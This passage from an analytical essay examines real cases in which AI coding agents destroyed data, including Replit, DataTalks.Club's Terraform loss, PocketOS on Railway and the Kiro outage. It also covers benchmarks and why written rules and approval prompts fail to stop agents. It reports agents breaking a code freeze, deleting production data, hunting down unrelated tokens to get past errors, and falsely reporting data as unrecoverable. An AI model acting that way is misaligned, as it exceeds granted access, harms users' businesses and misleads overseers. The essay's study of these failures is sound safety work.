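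An empty database is normal in the first few days of a project, and programmers usually run a push after changing the tables in the code. The agent's guess would therefore have been harmless in many projects like those it learned from. The best evidence against the guess is the agent's own tally of the damage. If it could report 1,206 executives after the deletion, it had some way to get that number, and comparing it with the empty result would have given the agent reason to doubt the result. But it may have found the number only when Lemkin demanded an explanation.

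On Replit, a single database served both development and production, although Masad's description of an agent "in development" deleting from "the production database" suggests there were two. An agent doing development work had good grounds to take it for a development database. The safe course was to treat any database on Replit as live, however new the project, but a model could hardly have learned that from other people's code.

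The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database also matches how most software works. Programmers return code to an earlier version with a tool such as Git, which ordinarily leaves the database unchanged, and a dropped table is lost unless someone has a backup. Replit was an exception. Its quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reversed. Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, so it probably relied on the general rule. That rule does not explain the agent's statement that it had destroyed all the database versions, because that statement was about its own actions. The successful rollback shows that it was false.

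### Why Lemkin's beliefs were easy to form

Lemkin trusted the freeze even though he had already watched the agent ignore several. He seems to have misjudged how bad the next breach would be more than how likely it was. Until then, the breaches had led to overwritten pages, made-up data and lost time. He wrote that his technical chief had taught him that rule number one was never to touch the production database. Someone with that training may think the rule is too obvious to state, and would expect even a careless contractor to hesitate before wiping a client's records.

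A manager at a software company can usually enforce a code freeze by withdrawing everyone's permission to publish. On Replit, the freeze consisted of sentences in a conversation and a file, and the agent kept all its permissions. The written directive covered all changes, including database pushes, and the agent itself later described the freeze as one on "code and action". The term "code freeze" is looser, and a literal reader might think it allows a push, which changes the database but can leave the code untouched.

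SaaStr's article says, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." Separate databases are so common that few experienced people would think to ask whether they had them. Replit's interface probably strengthened the assumption. Lemkin had described testing his app and then clicking "Deploy" to push it to production, which suggests a move from one place to another. Deploying did move the code, but the data stayed in the same database.

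The user believed the records were lost because the agent told him so. The Stack suggests that he should have read the manual, which was available. But the vendor's own product had flatly denied that the records could be recovered, a day or so after his attempt to roll back the code had failed. The agent was also confessing in the strongest terms, and rated the damage 95 out of 100. People who admit that much seldom overstate the harm they did, and it would be natural to read the agent's confession the same way.

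### Why Replit shared one database

A single database was simpler, which Thom gives as the benefit of the old design in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a later post on the company's blog. With two databases, each change to the structure of the tables, called a migration, has to happen twice, the second time on tables that hold customers' data. A failed migration is difficult for a beginner to repair, and many of Replit's customers cannot program. For someone with a prototype and no users, a second database adds work when there is no customer data to protect.

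Replit also had signs that its customers were building more than prototypes. The Register notes that Replit called itself the safest place for vibe coding and publicised an operations manager without coding skills whose software had saved his company $145,000. An app that saves a company that much money probably holds some of its data.

In the thread *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD* on Replit's user forum, a user wishes for a test database beside the live one, and someone replies that Replit had no direct support for separating them. In another thread, *Ability to roll back to a Deployed version*, a user reports that the agent erased an existing database when asked to add something to it, called the data unrecoverable and started a new database, which set the user back by weeks. The first thread presumably dates from before Replit introduced separate databases, and the second may too. If so,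 Replit's own forum already contained a report of an accident much like Lemkin's, including the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered.

Replit probably knew about the danger before the deletion. On 19 July Lemkin wrote that the company was promising improvements soon, and Masad began rolling out separate databases within days of the deletion, which suggests the change was already planned. Replit may have falsely believed that customers would not entrust real data to the agent before the separate databases were ready.

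### What Replit changed

In a post on 20 July, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, with staging environments to follow. The agent would have to search Replit's documentation, and the company was working on a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. He reminded users that they could restore a whole project from backup with one click, and he offered Lemkin a refund.

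Separating the development and production databases addresses Replit's belief that one database was enough and Lemkin's belief that there were already two. The next customer who assumes what Lemkin did will be right. The separation also limits the damage from the agent's mistake about an empty database, since the same push would now wipe a development copy. Replit launched the feature in beta for new apps first. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, developers had to move changes into production themselves, which puts a person between the agent's work and the live data.

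The planning mode only partly addresses Lemkin's belief about the freeze. While the mode is on, the agent cannot change anything, whether or not it follows instructions. But a user who wants the agent to work on one page and leave the rest alone must still rely on instructions. Tom's Hardware concluded from Masad's post that the agent should now obey a freeze command. Masad had promised only the planning mode, and SaaStr's article expresses doubt that it would enforce a freeze. A customer who relied on the Tom's Hardware reading would hold much the same false belief as Lemkin.

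The restore function existed before the accident, so when Masad mentioned it he did not change the product, but he corrected the belief among Lemkin and other customers that a deletion had to be final. Requiring the agent to search the documentation addresses its false belief about rollback. Masad's post includes no measure to stop the agent from inferring that a command is safe because a result is empty. It also includes no requirement that a person approve destructive commands, although Lemkin had publicly asked why a production database had no such guardrail.

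Replit's documentation from the summer of 2026 describes a product that differs a good deal from the one Lemkin used. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published app connects to its own. To look at live data, the agent reads a copy that it cannot write to and that may lag slightly behind, according to Replit's *Development and production*. A setting called `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can have the value "production" in a workspace that uses the development database, because it describes Replit's platform, not the customer's app. The documentation warns about this, but an agent or a user who missed the warning could conclude that a change had reached customers when it had not.

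Replit has also changed how rollbacks work. According to its *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and then only the development database. To recover live data, the user has to run a separate point-in-time restore, which returns the production database to its state at a chosen moment. In July 2025 the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not bring back his production records, but the same statement would be correct for the current version of Replit.

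## How do coding agents misread the systems they act on?

The Replit agent probably trusted an empty query result. Other coding agents have destroyed data because they worked from the wrong record, mistook one system for another, or did not know what a command would do to the files they were working with. It matters which false belief the agent held, because each needs different feedback to correct it. The reports are seldom conclusive about this, since they usually come from users describing the damage afterwards.

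### An outdated record

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning in free online courses. In February 2026 he lost two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores, and got them back a day later. He gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Rootly interviews him in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so both accounts are first-hand but come from the same witness.

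Grigorev managed his servers and databases with Terraform, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, can create or destroy entire setups. Terraform works from two descriptions. The configuration files describe the resources the user wants. The state file, besides listing the resources that Terraform already manages, links each name in the configuration to a real object at the cloud provider, so that "course database" refers to one particular database. Three commands use these files:

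- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete;
- `terraform apply` makes those changes;
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists.

Terraform's state file is a process model. It is like a thermostat's stored temperature, the configuration is like the setpoint, and Terraform acts on the difference. Terraform can update the file's entries by querying the cloud provider, but it checks only the resources that the file already lists.

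Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Anthropic's Claude Code, his coding agent, advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops, and he thought his Terraform state file was in shared online storage when it was still on the old machine. Terraform therefore started from an empty record, and its plan listed about a hundred resources to create, where he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already applying the plan while he read it. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had created some duplicate resources.

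The false record had done little harm so far. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, show him the list, and leave production alone. Meanwhile he archived the Terraform folder on his old laptop, including the state file, and copied the archive to his new laptop. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent, which was still deleting duplicates, unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the course database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic database snapshots.

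The agent's argument was sound for the state file that had been in the folder earlier that evening. That file listed the duplicates, so `terraform destroy` would have removed only those. The file that replaced it listed production, and the agent and Grigorev both had a false belief about what it contained. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, call this file stale. It was the older of the two, but the production resources it listed did exist. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which confused the automation about what was "real". That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because Terraform could destroy production only once it had a record of production.

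Grigorev did not notice the swap, but the agent had made it, and the command that unpacked the archive was presumably still in its context. If so, the agent had the evidence it needed but failed to draw the conclusion. Terraform can list the contents of a state file in a second or two, and the list would have included the course database. By default, `terraform destroy` also shows what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which removes the wait.

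AWS had kept a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers came back with 1,943,200 rows. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, so every machine uses the same record, and he now runs Terraform himself.

### The wrong database

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the next accident to 28 July 2026. The only witness account is a Reddit post by the developer of a personal website, and the technical details come from reports based on that post.

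Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives the fullest account. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and content. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's tables consistent with a program's code. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the "shadow database".

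Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog, explains why this was destructive. Older versions of Prisma work out what a database should look like by replaying all its past migrations in a scratch database, called the shadow database. The shadow database has to start empty, so Prisma wipes it before every run without asking. Prisma usually creates it automatically, but hosting companies often forbid that, and the user then has to supply the address of one. The documentation warns users not to supply the address of the real database.

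Prisma cleared all 22 tables in the live database, as it does with any shadow database, and rebuilt the structure from the project's folder of past migrations, which was out of date. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with user accounts, reviews and likes. Prisma did not recreate the tables for blog posts and access keys, because the old migrations did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and copies elsewhere.

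According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test one. The command is consistent with that explanation and at least two others. The agent may have known that the address was the live one without knowing that Prisma wipes any database whose address is in that field. A command called "diff" sounds as though it changes nothing. Or the agent may have needed an address to run the command and used the only one it had.

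A label reading "production" would have helped if the agent was wrong about which database it was using, but if it misunderstood the command, it needed the warning in Prisma's documentation. Rerunning the agent on a copy of the project, once with the label and once with the warning, could show which mistake the agent made.

Mistaken identity probably better explains another accident that Madden describes. A user asked an agent to add one field to a database's structure, and the agent dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which holds settings such as the database address, pointed at production, and the tool didn't check for this. Madden concludes that such accidents are failures of the tool, not of the agent. That conclusion suits his employer, since his post advertises a new version of Prisma, but he also admits that the old version was dangerous, which goes against his employer's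 interest.

Agents make the same kind of mistake with files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents and settings, for a temporary backup. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clear out the temporary files that agents leave behind. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including his home directory, and it did refuse. But the test's cleanup step reused a variable name that the test had given to the home directory, so it deleted that directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

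### Unknown behaviour of the system

An agent can correctly identify the files it is working on and still be wrong about what a command will do to them. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since been deleted, so the evidence for this case is now press reports.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to make a series of repairs to software that analyses past stock-option prices. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the files, which the developer called a mirror.

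The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is an entry in the Windows file system that looks like a folder but leads to a different folder on the same computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains what happened next:

1. The agent wrote its own script in Python to delete the old mirror.
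2. It designed the script not to follow symbolic links, which are another kind of pointer from one place in the file system to another.
3. A junction is not a symbolic link, so the script treated each one as an ordinary folder and went in.
4. Inside, it found the live files and deleted them too.

The script removed 55,550 files in all. It also deleted much of the store in which Git keeps a project's contents and history. Git's index still listed 7,221 file paths, but Git could no longer recover their contents.

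The agent understood most of the situation correctly. The developer had given it the rule about live files, it was working on the right folder, and it had foreseen that pointers might lead out of the mirror. But it did not know that Windows also has junctions, a second kind of pointer that a test for symbolic links does not detect. Python has had a separate test for junctions since 2023, so anyone who knew to look could have found this out. An agent that has already taken a precaution against a danger has less reason to check for it again.

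An independent count of the mirror's files would have exposed the error, because the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained. A preview of the paths to be deleted might not have helped. Paths through a junction look as if they lie inside the mirror, so the preview would have repeated the script's mistake. The agent noticed afterwards and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

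Redirected folders may have contributed to another loss on Windows. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that OpenAI's Codex agent wiped about 240 GB from a downloads folder and other places. The user had earlier redirected Windows' standard folders to another drive to save space. An agent that assumed the default locations would have been wrong about where those folders were, but the redirection may have been unrelated to the loss.

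The PocketOS agent also wrongly assumed that a deletion would affect only staging. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, quotes its later admission that this was a guess.

### A misread result

The errors so far came before the command. An agent can also get the command right and misjudge what it did.

Most commands return a code that indicates success or failure, but a script can report success even when a command inside it has failed. If the harness cuts off a slow command, the agent sees a timeout, and the command may have done all, part or none of its work. Grigorev's first mistake with Terraform left a half-finished result like this, because the duplicates Terraform had already created remained after he cancelled the operation.

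One missed error can lead an agent to destroy files. In an invented example, an agent tries to move ten files into a new folder called `archive`, but doesn't notice that the command to create the folder failed. On Linux and macOS, the usual command for moving a file, `mv`, renames the file if no folder of that name exists. The first file therefore becomes a file called `archive`, and each later move replaces it with the next file without asking. Every move reports success, so the agent believes all ten files are in the folder, when only the last one is left. If the agent had listed the contents of `archive` after the first move, it would have found the mistake before losing any files.

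The opposite mistake, believing that a command failed when it worked, can do just as much harm. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool describes asking for help with access to an administrator account. The tool seemed unable to connect to the database, and the user stopped the command and then found the database empty. The agent said it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had accidentally deleted all the tables. If that is accurate, the connection had worked long enough to delete them. But nobody has verified the post, the agent gave its explanation after the event, and the user, not the agent, may have been the one misled about the connection.

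Better evidence comes from comparing what agents report with what they did. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, ran small open-weight models as agents on test databases and then checked the databases directly. At least 4% of the reports that agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. In a further 17% of the damaging runs, the agent wrote no report because it had run out of turns. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since their scoring also accepts some misleading reports. Larger commercial models may do better. A false report doesn't prove a false belief, because an agent can leave out something that is in its context.

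### How often agents do harm in tests

Accident reports cannot show how common such errors are, because they omit the occasions on which nothing went wrong. SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, counts those occasions too. It scores the state of the workspace when the agent has finished, regardless of what the agent said, so an agent that describes a careful plan and then deletes the wrong folder scores badly. According to Kaya and colleagues, every model tested on SABER had a harmful-action rate above 54%.

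SABER's rates are proportions of its own tasks, and benchmark designers choose informative tasks. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't mean that a coding agent harms its user's system more than half the time in everyday work. Estimating the everyday rate would require knowing how often everyday tasks contain similar hazards. A 54% score would correspond to harm in about one task in 1,850 if one everyday task in 1,000 contained such a hazard, and in about one in 185,000 if one in 100,000 did.

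The definition of harm also affects the figure. Kaya and colleagues gave agents tasks with unannounced hazards, but counted harm only when protected records were permanently lost even after an attempt to recover them. By that measure, the models' rates ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% on databases with their standard settings. This count excludes deletions that the database can undo, which the other study may count as harm. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so no single factor explains the gap between their results.

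Another limit of final-state scoring, which matters more for explaining accidents, is that it doesn't show what an agent believed. An agent that mistakes production for staging and one that knows the difference but ignores it both leave an empty production database. One group of losses in Kaya and colleagues' experiment is easier to interpret, because the agents had meant the commands for staging but emptied production.

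SABER's harm rates hardly changed between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. Larger models usually know more about tools and commands, so they should have done better if agents did harm mainly through ignorance of how commands behave. The result fits better with agents lacking information about the particular system, or having it and not checking. Kaya and colleagues also saw no clear effect of size, but they tested it with only one random seed. Neither result rules out ignorance of commands in individual cases, and the junction accident looks like such a case.

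### What the accident records count

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public reports of what has gone wrong, or could go wrong, with AI agents. The reports come from a search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press, with duplicates merged. The catalogue has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, each with a supporting source and a quotation from it.

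The registry separates events by how they became public. Its safety failures are events that no attacker triggered, which includes accidents like those at Replit and DataTalks.Club. It lists 92 such failures, 87 of which harmed someone, but some involve driverless vehicles and other machines that don't run on generative models. The last two columns of the table cover only generative systems in which the agent itself acted, with totals summed from the registry's breakdown by level of autonomy.

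| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative agent acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The number of relevant records is therefore 38, not 487, and not all of these are coding accidents. Some are cases where an agent published something nobody had asked it to publish.

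The 34 harmful cases don't show that an agent's unprompted errors do harm 89% of the time, because an agent that nearly deletes a database seldom makes the news. Kumar and colleagues note that their counts depend on who publishes, that one research site supplies the largest block of records, and that people seldom report controls that worked. They rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge how well controls work. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products.

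The registry has fields for the type of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the event, which controls were in place and what followed, but none for what the agent believed about the system it was acting on. The junction accident and the Terraform accident would both fit the trigger category "Autonomous action without an adversary". Another label, for agents that use a legitimate tool unsafely within their permissions, also describes both accidents, though one agent didn't know about a feature of Windows and the other had lost track of a file.

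Better labels alone would not fill the gap, because the sources often lack the facts. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how controls performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools reads "unknown" in every record. Witnesses can report such details much more easily than they can report what the agent believed.

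## What do users get wrong about what an agent can reach?

Jer Crane did not know that the coding agent working in his company's staging environment had credentials that let it delete the production database. On 24 April 2026 the agent deleted it, and the database's backups disappeared too. Users also often expect a written rule or an approval prompt to stop an agent the way a lock would, which makes misjudging its access more dangerous.

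### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which Crane founded, makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Most of what is known about the agent's side comes from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that he put on X the next day. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the following steps:

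1. During a routine task in staging, the agent came upon a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is the disk where a database keeps its files.
3. It went looking for an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains.
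4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway orders. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.

Railway's API deleted the volume at once. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

He doesn't explain what the mismatch was, but programmers sometimes fix one on a development machine by deleting the disk volume. Some database packages store their password on the volume the first time they start, so changing the password in the settings later has no effect, and the application can't log in. Wiping the volume makes the database start afresh with the new password. If the agent had this kind of problem, it used a familiar fix, which might have done no harm in a staging environment with nothing worth keeping.

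The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

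On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, also says the customer has all the data back. Railway then changed its API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case in its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the deletion as the reason for the change. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer how much access each kind of token gives.

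### What each party believed

| Who held it | False belief | What was true | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The deletion would affect only staging | The volume held the production database | Railway's documentation, or a look at which service used the volume |
| Crane | The token was good only for managing domains | It gave access to everything in his Railway account | A list of the token's powers when he created it |
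| Crane | The volume's backups would be there if he lost the volume | Deleting the volume took its backups with it | A sentence in Railway's documentation |
| Crane, after the deletion | The newest recoverable copy was three months old | Railway could restore the data | A prompt answer from Railway |
| Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive | A deletion like this was impossible | The API allowed it to anyone with a broad enough token | A trial deletion through the API |

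The evidence for the agent's belief is its later answer to Crane, in which it called the belief a guess but did not make clear what it had guessed. The agent may have thought it had the identifier of a volume that only staging used, or that deleting a shared volume would remove only staging's copy.

Crane based his belief about the token on the one job he wanted it for. Neither a token's characters nor its name in a file shows what else it can do, and he says Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning. Railway had narrower kinds of token, but Abdelwahab admits that the page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the job needed.

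Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a suitable token existed. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token works everywhere in the account, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project or even one environment. OAuth lets a user grant another company's app specific permissions. So Crane was still partly wrong about Railway's tokens after the accident.

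But a narrower token might not have saved the database. As Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens are restricted in where they work but not in what they can do there. A token for managing a live product's web addresses has to work in production, where it could presumably also delete a volume. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, but it could not have managed production domains. Crane needed a token limited to one kind of operation, which his post asks for.

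Crane quotes Cooper's reply on X as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." According to Abdelwahab, Railway has evals, which are tests of how an AI system behaves, for its own agent, and that agent also holds destructive changes for the user to review. Cooper may have been thinking of that agent, but Crane's came from another company and called the API directly. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf explains that the grace period had covered deletions through the dashboard for some time, while the API used a different operation without one. Anyone who knew Railway mainly through its dashboard could reasonably have shared Cooper's belief. Cooper was also reacting quickly to a customer's emergency, so his reply may show surprise more than a settled view.

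Crane had better reason to believe the recent data were gone than Lemkin had at Replit, where he was relying on what the agent told him. Abdelwahab says the deletion through the API also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, even for customers who don't set up backups, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. The recovery presumably relied on one of these copies, though Abdelwahab does not say which.

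### Was it the user's fault?

Many readers blamed Crane. One person in the Railway thread thought other customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". A reader of the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes, and another answered that the new generation of programmers let their agents confirm everything automatically. Jacobs says PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure instead of in a test environment.

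The complaint about the stored token is partly right. Programmers have long known not to leave powerful credentials in ordinary files, and without that file the agent might have had to stop and ask. But people protect a credential according to what they think it can do. Crane says he would never have stored this one had he known it could delete a production volume, and Railway accepts that its own page made the mistake easy to make.

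People who ask why Crane gave the agent permission share his false belief that an agent can do only what someone has decided to let it do. Nobody at PocketOS decided that the agent should delete volumes. Jacobs's objection has the same problem, because by Crane's account the agent was working in staging, but it could reach production from the machine it was using. The point about automatic confirmation may or may not apply, because Crane's post doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request.

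Some critics defended Railway's design. Crane had complained that Railway never made the agent type "DELETE". In a Hacker News discussion that Brian Lovin reproduces on his website, a commenter asks where one would type it, since an API takes requests from programs. That's a fair point, and an agent could supply the word as easily as it supplied the token. But other safeguards are possible, such as the delay Railway's dashboard already had, which required no typing.

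Crane is most open to criticism over his backups. His whole business depended on the database, the documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy he could restore himself was three months old. A recent copy held by another company would have limited the accident to a short disruption, whether an agent, an employee or a hardware fault had caused it. Crane had a duty to keep one, and he could have done so without knowing what his agent could reach, but to guard the token properly he needed information that Railway had not put in front of him.

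### Why reach is hard to see

A coding agent on a programmer's computer normally runs under the programmer's account. The operating system treats its commands as if the programmer had typed them, so the agent can read the programmer's files and use any service where the programmer is still logged in. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that agents have to rely on operating system permissions, which were not designed for such fine control. An operating system can easily keep one user out of another's files, but it has much more trouble distinguishing what a user intended from what a program the user started does on its own.

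An agent can also reach more than the files and connections it starts with. Credentials found there may give it access to other systems, which may contain further credentials, and so on. At PocketOS, the agent started with the files on a developer's machine. One file held a token that gave access to the whole Railway account, including the production volume. Users tend to think about the starting point, because that is where they choose a folder and set a task. To know everything the agent could reach, Crane would have had to know what every file contained and what every token allowed.

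Read-only access is more dangerous than it looks. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. An agent with read-only access to a folder can't change the folder, but if it can also send requests over the internet, it may be able to use a token in the folder to change anything the token controls. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They may have done so unknowingly, because a request to read a settings file seldom shows that the file contains a password.

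Other agents have also searched for another credential, as Crane's did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check on its coding agent's actions, gives examples from the company's log of internal incidents. In one, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens without asking. In another, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says one ordinary reason agents do damage is that they assume something is for testing when other people share it.

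People often grant broader permissions than a job needs because a narrow permission fails when the work changes, and someone then has to find out what is missing. Agents also choose overly broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that Anthropic staff asked to arrange read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the automatic check stopped it.

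### The Kiro outage

Even a company that builds both agents and permission systems can misjudge an agent's reach. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in outages at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. The newspaper's unnamed sources, as relayed by PC Gamer, said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. They linked this to a 13-hour interruption in December 2025.

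Amazon rejected the story in a statement. It said the cause was user error in the form of a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption had affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. It also began requiring a colleague to review access to production.

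Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, so it doesn't contradict the sources on this point. The misconfigured role explains how the agent could delete the environment, and the agent's choice, if the sources are right, explains why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean a person would have. One outage isn't enough to tell whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do.

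Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", The Decoder reports. So somebody at Amazon was wrong about what the engineer, and any agent working with the engineer's role, could change. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an Amazon spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. If the engineers did let Kiro work without intervention, they had either changed that default or approved its requests, and the public accounts don't show which.

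### Rules that look like locks

Crane had written safety rules into his project's configuration, and he believed that Cursor's own instructions to the agent also forbade destructive actions. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how companies might insure such losses, uses PocketOS and Replit as examples. It distinguishes between defining a limit and enforcing it. An instruction can define what an agent should do, but the paper doesn't count it as a control boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action with its tools and credentials. It would count a cloud policy that refuses the deletion request, or a gate that needs a second person's approval.

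A cloud policy refuses the request even if the agent has forgotten the rule, misunderstood it, or believes it is working on a test system. A written rule affects only what the agent decides, so it can fail whenever the agent misunderstands the situation. The rule may drop out of a summary, as instructions did in Wang and colleagues' email experiment. Its wording may also not clearly cover what the agent does. The rule that Crane quotes from the agent's answer forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command. The agent later treated the rule as covering the deletion, as most people would, but a literal reader could have thought it didn't apply. Lemkin's code freeze left a similar gap.

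Many projects include a rules file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads when it starts work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has examined whether agents follow the instructions in these files.

One small experiment shows how hard it is to measure whether a rules file restrains agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents that worked without asking for approval. They ran in an isolated environment that could connect only to a mock service and their vendor's API. The tasks tempted the agents to cross four boundaries, including a destructive shortcut and an endpoint that refused them. Because of a script error, a technical gate guarded three of the boundaries in every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Behind the gate, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps,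 three times without the file and twice with it. Without the gate, agents given a neutral file crossed in 4 of 60 runs.

A difference between three attempts and two does not show whether the file helps. The test does show that most agents stay within bounds most of the time even with no rules, which may be why users come to trust the rules. Someone who writes a rule and then sees no violation for weeks will probably credit the rule, although the agent might have behaved as well without it.

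### Prompts that look like locks

An approval prompt can block an action because the harness stops and waits for an answer. But it can protect the system only if it appears before the harmful action, the user can tell from it what will happen, and refusing actually prevents that outcome.

Approval prompts often don't appear at the step that matters. In Claude Code, for example, reading and searching files are on a built-in list of safe actions that need no approval. An agent can therefore find a token without alerting its user, and the first prompt may come only when the agent uses the token.

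The prompt may explain very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than a plan or a file diff. A user who saw Crane's command in such a prompt would have found the word `volumeDelete`, which should have been enough to make a careful reader stop. But the line identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the reader could not have seen from it whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

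Some commands can delete files without mentioning deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

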